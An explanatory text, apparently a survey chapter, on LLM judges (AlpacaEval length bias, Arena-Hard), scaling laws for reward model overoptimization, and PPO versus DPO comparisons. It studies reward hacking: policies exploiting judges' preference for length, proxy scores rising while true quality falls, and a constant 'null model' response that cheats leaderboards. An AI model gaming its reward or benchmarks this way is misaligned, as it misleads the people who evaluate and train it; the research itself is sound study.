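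AlpacaEval turned the 805 instructions into a public leaderboard. In its second version, GPT-4 Turbo both supplies the reference answers and acts as the judge. AlpacaEval initially did not correct for length because people also preferred longer answers. But once the leaderboard became popular, developers could raise their models' rankings by making the answers longer.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing only the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 50.0% against its own standard answers, as expected. The win rate fell to 22.9% when they asked for concise answers and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

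Their correction uses logistic regression to predict the judge's choices from three things: which model wrote the answer, how its length compares with the reference, and how difficult the instruction is. For model $m$ and reference model $b$, the predicted probability that $m$ wins on instruction $x$ is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{s.d.}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

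where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The $\theta$ terms represent the models' general quality, $\phi$ is the effect of length, and the last term allows each model to do better or worse on difficult instructions. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length matters less and less. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all 805 instructions.

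Suppose that, for one instruction, the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.9. The sum is 0.5, which gives the model a 62% chance of winning. If its answer had been as short as the reference answer, the length term would have been zero and the chance would have fallen to 40%.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 41.9% with the concise prompt and 51.6% with the detailed one, a much smaller range than before. The correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena is a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

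The open models that had undergone preference training lost the most places. One of them, with answers averaging 2,521 characters, fell from 33.2% to 29.7% and dropped eight places. An older GPT-4 model with answers less than half as long rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. If so, some of the apparent benefit of preference training on the leaderboard came from length.

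The correction estimates the win rate as if the answers had equal length, which can penalize a model whose longer answers are more complete. It also leaves some room for manipulation. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate varied from 23% to 29% when researchers changed only the requested length. Tatsu Lab's developers also warn on the *alpaca eval* package page that judges may favor style over factual accuracy, and that the instructions may not represent advanced uses.

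### Arena-Hard and the constant answer

Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and grouped them into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo scored the prompts on seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. After removing low-scoring prompts and topics, they took two prompts from each of 250 topics.

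The judge writes its own answer to a prompt before comparing the model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. It rates the two answers against each other on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with their order swapped. Evaluating a model takes 1,000 judgments and costs about $20.

Difficult prompts separated the models more clearly. Arena-Hard gave non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals for 87.4% of the pairs among 20 models, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench, an earlier benchmark of 80 conversations. This matters for research on training methods, which may compare versions of a model that differ only slightly.

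The paper's abstract reports a 98.6% correlation with human rankings. The researchers got this figure by using Chatbot Arena's difficult English prompts and correcting both rankings for length and formatting. The correlation with the ordinary English ranking was 93.2%. Length-controlled AlpacaEval scored 91.9% in the same test, below the 98% from its own paper, which covered a different set of models. These correlations seem to depend quite a lot on which models and prompts the researchers include.

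The results also depend on the judge. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus lowered Arena-Hard's correlation with the ordinary ranking from 93.2% to 77.0%. Combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro raised it to 96.5%.

GPT-4 Turbo was also slightly biased towards models from OpenAI, its developer. It ranked five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places higher than people did, and four Anthropic models an average of one place lower (the paper gives 0.8, apparently because it divided by five). Dubois and colleagues had found a similar but limited effect on AlpacaEval. When Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large were used as judges, both still ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves.

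Correcting for style worked better on Arena-Hard. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give detailed answers raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5. After the correction, the model scored 39.8 with that instruction and 41.7 without it.

None of this protected the benchmarks from deliberate cheating. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that gave the same uninformative response to every instruction. It had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard, enough to rank among the top models. They constructed the response without access to the benchmarks' instructions, so keeping them secret would not have prevented the attack.

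Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a response by accident. But the result shows that a high correlation with human rankings guarantees little about models unlike those used to calculate it, whose responses were all attempts to answer the question.

Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* dates the latest official AlpacaEval leaderboard to December 27, 2024. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, the second version of Arena-Hard has 500 new difficult prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges.

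### Agreement between judges and people

How often LLM judges agree with people varies with the task and the expertise of the human raters, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). The paper cites the 2023 MT-Bench research for agreement above 80% on general chat.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared its judge with human raters in an experiment on persuasive arguments. The judge matched the majority of raters 72.0% of the time, while any two raters agreed 56.0% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a majority is usually easier to match than an individual. A fairer test left out one rater at a time and checked whether the judge agreed with the remaining raters at least as well as the omitted rater did. The judge did so 84.1% of the time. It was therefore a reasonable substitute for an individual rater, though the experiment covered only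 one topic, on which people barely agreed.

Judges can also recognize the same qualities as people but weigh them differently, so a judge that describes answers accurately may still give the wrong reward. In one comparison from *JudgeProfile* (2026), people and language models agreed that answer A was warmer and answer B more direct. Fifteen of the 21 language models preferred A overall, but four of the seven people preferred B. This case is only an illustration, because the human majority was narrow and answer A was incomplete in the dataset.

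Language models used as judges still have familiar biases, including those listed in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, such as favoring answers because of their order and favoring their own writing. Later research linked the preference for their own writing to how familiar the text is to the judge. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) locates position and length biases inside open-weight judges, whose internal workings outsiders can inspect, and develops a way to switch them off. It warns that someone could use the same technique to strengthen the biases.

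For training, these biases are more worrying than random mistakes. Flipping a quarter of AlpacaFarm's labels at random made the reward harder to learn, but it did not change which answer should win on average. A judge's preference for length biases every comparison toward the longer answer, and collecting more labels from the same judge won't remove that bias.

Consistency is therefore a poor test of a judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes an experiment in which two small local models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings. It also cites evidence that a panel of small judges from different model families can agree with human ratings better than one large judge does. Arena-Hard similarly improved when it combined two judges.

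A judge model's verdicts also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how finely judges graded answers, whether they used written critiques, and whether they evaluated several answers together. These choices substantially affected the quality of the judgments and their usefulness for improving a model's answers. Two experiments with the same judge model can therefore train their policies on different rewards.

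## Experiments in which one reward model plays the human judge

Measuring over-optimization with human judges is expensive because researchers need many judgments at many points along each training run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model as the judge. They could query it as often as they liked and plot how the judge's scores changed as optimization became stronger.

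### The gold model and its proxies

The judge, or "gold" reward model, had six billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to train models on human preferences. The experiment had five steps:

1. A supervised policy writes pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scores both answers, and the researchers label the higher-scoring one as preferred.
3. A smaller proxy reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learns to predict those labels.
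4. PPO or best-of-n sampling optimizes the policy's answers against the proxy.
5. The gold model scores the optimized answers, but these scores play no part in the optimization.

Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth of them for validation. They shifted the scores so the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

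### Where the curves peak

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

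The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the gain from optimization, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that gain shrinks and becomes a loss. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so its peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, $\alpha/2\beta$, as the maximum score.) The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so its peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

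The paper plots the fitted coefficients without printing their values, so the numbers in this example are only illustrative. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.15, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.40 |

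By 60,000 samples, the gain in gold score has fallen by a third from its peak. At $d = 4$, twice the distance at which the score peaks, the gold score would return to zero, and the chosen answers would be no better than a single random sample.

If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when $d = e^{1.5}$, or 4.48, which is a KL divergence of about 20. It falls back to zero at a divergence of about 148.

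Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on a run of up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new scores accurately, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same variance. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected gold score of 1. The noise exaggerates the gain, but the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score.

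The gold score can fall only if its relation to the proxy score changes as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues think this happens because the optimized answers become unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. They link $\alpha$ to the effect of noise and $\beta$ mostly to unfamiliar answers. A reader doubted that the two effects separate so neatly, and Gao agreed in *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* that the distinction is blurry outside some simple cases.

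### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, while $\beta$ shrank as the proxies grew. Even a small decrease in $\beta$ has a large effect because $\beta$ is inside an exponent. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.16 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 70 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.34.

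More comparisons also helped, but the coefficients showed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while training once on 8,000 improved it substantially. This 2,000-comparison threshold is probably not universal, since GRUE's much larger preference model learned its one narrow task from 417 comparisons.

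The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for the effect of data. They treat training as choosing the best response from a large pool whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a prompt makes a share $p$ of the pool relevant, then $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ can raise the expected reward by at most

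$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many normal draws improves only slowly with the number of draws. If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%. The formula also suggests a KL budget of around $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one mostly adds risk.

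Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It is harder to use for setting a budget, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. Their tests used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the policy's responses, so the same budget may not suit PPO.

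### KL divergence as a budget

PPO increases KL divergence much faster than best-of-n does. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples adds only about 4 to the divergence, because best-of-n never moves far from the initial policy. Each PPO update starts from the result of the previous one, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to lower it, so a divergence of 10 can be extreme for best-of-n but modest for PPO.

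Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a wider gap between the two scores at first but reached a higher peak gold score. The higher peak supports using reinforcement learning when the reward model is already available, and it agrees with PPO's small lead over best-of-n in AlpacaFarm.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, though popular, did no more for quality than stopping the training early. They turned it off in most of their experiments. When they varied it, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved but not on the strength of the penalty. At the same distance, a penalty raised only the proxy score.

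On GRUE's film reviews, policies trained without the KL constraint produced repetitive praise. These policies had also moved further from the original model, and stopping them earlier might have prevented the problem, so this doesn't contradict the result. Gao wrote in a post that the result held in other environments but not under some other training settings, and that he was less confident in it than in the rest of the paper.

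### Over-optimization without reinforcement learning

Best-of-n over-optimizes without changing the model, so avoiding reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether over-optimization also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model to exploit. It covered DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same preference pairs.

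They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. For each method, they tried seven values of the coefficient that controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

All three methods over-optimized. As the coefficient allowed more drift, the win rate rose and then fell. Many of the models allowed the most drift did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model started to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

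The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The results therefore support the claim that win rates rise and then fall as KL divergence grows, but they don't show that DPO follows the same law as PPO.

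The cause seems to be that the loss on preference pairs leaves too much undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where one person prefers the first to the second and another prefers the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when the model gives those two responses equal probability. It could give each a probability of one half, or give nearly all its probability to the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated environment, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

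*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines ordinary overfitting as doing better on the training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model, by contrast, does improve at the proxy task, but that task is no longer the right one. The early decline under DPO is hard to attribute to repetition, because it began before the models had seen any comparison twice. The decline also didn't show up in the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at telling preferred summaries from rejected ones had little or no relation to its win rate.

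### Whether a gold model can replace people

The main objection to all these experiments is that the gold model is itself a proxy. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it was a neural network of the same family as the small models, which learned from its labels. If both the gold model and the small models overrate long answers, for example, the gold score will keep rising as the answers become too long, and the experiment will understate over-optimization. The experiment could also overstate it, because heavily optimized answers may be unfamiliar to the gold model too, and part of a fall in its score could be scoring error.

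One riddle in the paper shows how far the gold model can be from human judgment. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 sampling chose "A sponge", the usual answer, which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000 samples, the proxy chose an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles. The gold model scored that answer higher, at 0.55, though few people would agree with that ranking. This is only one example, so it is weak evidence about the averages.

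Gao's post lists three gaps in training on human feedback. The reward model can fail on unfamiliar outputs, it can fit its training labels imperfectly, and the labels can differ from what people really want. The gold-model experiments cover only the first two. Gao suggests that the third is plausibly where most of the difficulty lies.

Human ratings also fell after too much optimization in both Stiennon and colleagues' study and AlpacaFarm, so the effect is not just an artifact of using a neural network as the judge. But neither study measured enough points to test the exact formulas, so a gold model's coefficients may not reliably predict where human ratings will peak.

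The true reward doesn't always rise before it falls, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with a small model whose true rewards are all known. The true reward fell from the start when the proxy overrated an output that was already common. When the proxy instead overrated outputs that were initially rare, the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and later fell to 0.40. An early gain may depend on the proxy's worst errors being on outputs the policy rarely produces at first.

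### Remedies

Limiting the KL divergence is the most common remedy, but it works only if extreme errors are rare enough. Suppose the reference model produces a certain bad response one time in a million. A policy that produces it one time in a thousand can have a KL divergence from the reference model of only about 0.006. If the proxy overrates the response by 10,000 points, that change still raises the average proxy reward by about 10. A limit on divergence is safer when the reward function can't give such extreme scores.

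Ensembles use disagreement between several reward models as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applies this approach in the gold-model setting. Suppose four reward models give one answer scores of 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 2.1, and another answer 3.5, 3.4, 3.6 and 0.5. The second answer has the higher average, 2.75 against 1.95. A pessimistic reward could use the lowest score instead, which favors the first answer by 1.8 to 0.5. Alternatively, it could subtract the variance of the scores from their average, which favors the first answer by about 1.94 to 1.06.

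An ensemble helps only when its models make different mistakes. If all four learned from the same comparisons that long answers are good, they will all make that mistake. *PIRA* (2025), which is about training more robust reward models, says ensembles give only partial protection. Gao expected a simple ensemble of ten models with 10 million parameters each to do much worse than one model with 100 million, though he was guessing and had run few such experiments.

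A developer can also replace the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing a run of distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh labels. Adding up the rounds gives

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

so the gain over a single round is $\beta d\log k$. With the illustrative coefficients and two rounds, the gold score at $d = 4.48$ rises from 0.90 to 1.52. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the rounds became too short, and they didn't test it.

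*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a more continuous version, in which the reward model uses the policy's internal activations and adapts during training. The paper illustrates the problem with a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. A fixed reward model would keep giving them high scores however often the policy apologized.

Other researchers use a small number of trusted judgments to choose how hard to optimize. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines a pool of models when generating answers and sets their weights using a few samples with gold scores. This needs fewer gold scores than training on them throughout, but the samples need to represent the prompts that people will send.

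A reward model that is more accurate on a fixed test set can still produce a worse policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge creative writing, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But when both kinds supplied preferences for online DPO, the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

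Training a reasoning judge had mixed effects. With a trained judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and fell to 501 by step 460. With the untrained version of the same judge, the policy had 542 points at that step. On the usual Elo scale, the first policy at its peak would beat the one at step 460 about 85% of the time. Judges from partway through training also sometimes produced better policies than the finished, more accurate judge.

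These results depend heavily on the choice of gold judge. That judge agreed 79% of the time with the Reddit votes used to label the stories, all of which were written by people. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a different learned judge, but the result was inconclusive. Their clearest practical finding is that larger verdict-only judges kept helping even when they were bigger than the policy.

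In that experiment, stopping at the peak would have avoided the whole 300-point loss. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists early-stopping indicators among the remedies, and recommends combining limits on the policy with changes to the reward. The proxy's score keeps rising past the peak, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop. They can check with people instead, but this is fairly expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop in win rate between two checkpoints, a developer needs about 1,600 independent comparisons for each. At AlpacaFarm's price of $300 per thousand, that costs nearly $500 per checkpoint.

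## PPO and DPO trained on the same preference data

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still over-optimize just as PPO does. It is simpler than PPO, which makes it attractive if it produces equally good models from the same human comparisons. Researchers have been testing whether it does since 2023, and the results have often depended on how well they ran the method that lost.

### From the KL-penalized reward to the DPO loss

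Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective that PPO maximizes. Rearranged, that solution expresses the reward through the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The difficulty is $Z$, which is a sum over every possible response. But $Z$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. If $y_w$ is the response people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, then

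$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

The earlier example with three responses shows that this works. At $\beta = 1$, the probability of response C rose from 0.20 to 0.53, and that of response A fell from 0.50 to 0.18. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.97 for C and −1.02 for A. They differ by about 2, which was the gap between the rewards of C and A.

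Under the usual assumption, people's choices depend only on this gap. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the right-hand side into the formula for human preferences, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the resulting probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

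where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in the AlpacaEval correction. A reward model learns from the same loss, except that its own scores take the place of the two log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that writing rewards this way excludes nothing important. It can represent any reward function up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, and such an amount changes neither people's choices nor the best policy.

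The size of each pair's update depends on how wrong the model is about that pair. If the log-ratios rank the pair incorrectly by a margin of 2, it gets a weight of 0.88, and if they rank it correctly by the same margin, it gets 0.12. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO is supervised in that it fits labeled examples from a fixed dataset, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as preference alignment in a "supervised learning-like fashion". But it also learns from rejected answers rather than only imitating good ones, and its target is the optimum of a reinforcement-learning objective. If DPO outperformed PPO, that would therefore suggest that PPO's sampling and policy gradients are unnecessary, not that the objective is wrong.

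The derivation guarantees that PPO and DPO give the same result only with enough data and perfect optimization. In practice, PPO's reward model scores responses that nobody has compared, and the KL penalty applies to those responses too, while the DPO loss includes only the responses in the dataset.

### The original tests

Rafailov and colleagues first used a film-review task that is also in GRUE. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, had it write continuations, and used a sentiment classifier to choose the more positive continuation in each pair as the preferred one. Because the classifier defined the true reward, they could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence.

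The experiment included 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and each policy was tested every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly and had extra tuning. That version had a perfect reward, so a faulty reward model can't explain its lower score, and PPO must have optimized less well. The result is good evidence that DPO was easier to run well on this task, but nobody read the reviews to check whether they had improved.

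The summarization test used Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. All the methods fine-tuned the same version of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. Rafailov and colleagues had hardly tuned DPO's $\beta$. More supervised training on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve the results, so the rejected summaries seem to have helped.

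PPO was much more sensitive to temperature than DPO. At high temperatures, where sampling is more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J without fine-tuning.

The researchers also asked people to compare the summaries directly. The choice of prompt for GPT-4 turned out to matter a lot:

| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary is better | 47% | 27% | 13% |
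| GPT-4, also asked which is more concise | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| People | 58% | 43% | 17% |

With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 rated PPO above DPO. The researchers found that this prompt led GPT-4 to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people liked, so they used the other prompt for their main results. That was reasonable because they could check the choice against human judgments. Without those judgments, a researcher could have reported either method as better by choosing the prompt that favored it.

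The human result for DPO comes from 272 responses. If the responses were independent, the 58% has a margin of error of about six points, so people probably did prefer DPO. They also chose the supervised model's summaries over PPO's 43% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did.

DPO also outperformed PPO on unfamiliar text. When the models trained on Reddit posts summarized news articles, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and preferred PPO's 26% of the time. The test was small, but one might have expected PPO to adapt better because it had trained on additional unlabeled posts.

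The dialogue test is weaker evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the 170,000 dialogues in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's preferred answers, and it did about as well as best-of-128 sampling. Their PPO model, however, was trained by someone else, and they found no settings that made it better than the base model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. This substitute may have been too weak, since PPO scored slightly higher than best-of-n in AlpacaFarm.

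### Better PPO, and harder tasks

ChatGPT and Claude both used PPO, yet DPO often scored higher than PPO on academic benchmarks. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) suspected that academic researchers had been running PPO badly.

They began with the weakness that may also explain DPO's over-optimization: its loss leaves the probability of unjudged responses undetermined. In their example, the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of zero. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a person preferred response 1 to response 2. If the policy gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

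$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^\beta\right)$$

This is as low as possible whenever $b$ is zero. The policy could give response 1 a probability of 1, which is what the person wanted. But it could also give response 1 a probability of 0.1 and response 3 a probability of 0.9, even though response 3 appears nowhere in the data. PPO cannot produce this second policy, because the KL penalty rules out any response with zero probability under the reference model.

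Xu and colleagues proved in general that every policy PPO can reach by optimizing a fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimize the DPO loss. DPO can therefore produce any bad policy that PPO can, as well as some that PPO cannot.

The example proves that the loss permits a bad solution, but not that training will reach it. If the model stored a separate score for each response, the DPO gradient would raise the score of response 1, lower that of response 2 and leave that of response 3 unchanged, so response 3 would never gain probability. But a neural network uses the same weights for all its responses, so training on responses 1 and 2 can also change the probability of response 3.

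Xu and colleagues showed this using small networks with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favoring them.

The researchers then looked at what PPO needed to work well. On introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, a supervised model with 34 billion parameters solved 38.6% within five attempts. Training it with a standard version of PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Three changes then improved PPO, each added to the one before:

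| Version of PPO | Introductory problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard, with small batches | 18.0% |
| With normalized advantages | 38.1% |
| With larger batches | 42.3% |
| With a slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |

The last change lets the reference model gradually follow the policy, so the KL penalty does not hold the policy too close to its starting point. A researcher who tried only the standard version would have concluded that PPO makes a good model much worse. But on dialogue, the same three changes raised an automatic score only from 0.706 to 0.718, so bad settings explain much less there.

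For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic dataset that Rafailov and colleagues had used. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers, PPO won 42% of the time and DPO 30%, and the rest were ties. Against the dataset's preferred answers, however, PPO won 57% of comparisons and DPO 55%. The paper reports no human ratings of these answers, and the original DPO experiments had shown that GPT-4's judgments could change with the prompt.

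A test on safety showed how much DPO depends on its starting model. The dataset, SafeRLHF, has separate labels for which answer is safer and which is more helpful, and Xu and colleagues wanted a model that put safety first. Learned evaluation models, which took no part in the training, scored the results:

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
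| DPO after SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |

PPO and plain DPO started from the same model, which had been trained on a different set of instructions. DPO did badly until the researchers fine-tuned that model on answers from the safety dataset. Removing some preference pairs then made DPO either fairly helpful or fairly safe, but no version matched PPO on both. Training DPO in rounds on newly generated answers made it almost perfectly safe but still unhelpful.

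Programming produced the largest gaps, but there the methods did not learn from the same preference data. PPO got a reward of 10 for a program that passed all the tests and 0 for any other. APPS has no preference pairs, so Xu and colleagues used an iterative version of DPO that labeled five of the model's own programs for each problem. The share of introductory problems solved within five attempts was:

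| Model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO's advantage over SFT grew with model size. At seven billion parameters, SFT was slightly ahead, contrary to the abstract's claim that PPO surpassed the other methods "in all cases". Iterative DPO made the SFT model worse at every size.

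On CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after supervised training and 22.4% after PPO. After ordinary DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none and produced many meaningless fragments of code. This drop looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of what DPO can do. It is still a practical warning, because DPO destroyed an ability the model already had, even though the labels were reliable.

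### Changing the algorithm or changing the data

The developers of Tülu 2.5, a family of open language models, made a more balanced comparison in 2024. They trained models with DPO and PPO from the same starting point on the same preference data, and repeated this with several datasets. PPO was better on average. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Nathan Lambert, one of the developers, puts the gain at 1.2 points on their overall score. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO led by 3.4 points.

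The 3.4-point advantage on AlpacaEval may be weaker evidence than the smaller gain on the other tests. Lambert describes the PPO models as "extremely yappy", even though they scored well after the correction for length, and cites them as an example of why nobody should trust AlpacaEval blindly.

The choice of preference data affected results more than the choice between PPO and DPO. The researchers compared 14 preference datasets and got the best results from varied, synthetic data with separate ratings for different aspects of each answer, such as helpfulness and honesty. Better data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to eight points. The accuracy of the preferences also mattered more than the quality of the answers being compared. A developer with mediocre preference data would probably gain more from replacing it than from switching from DPO to PPO.

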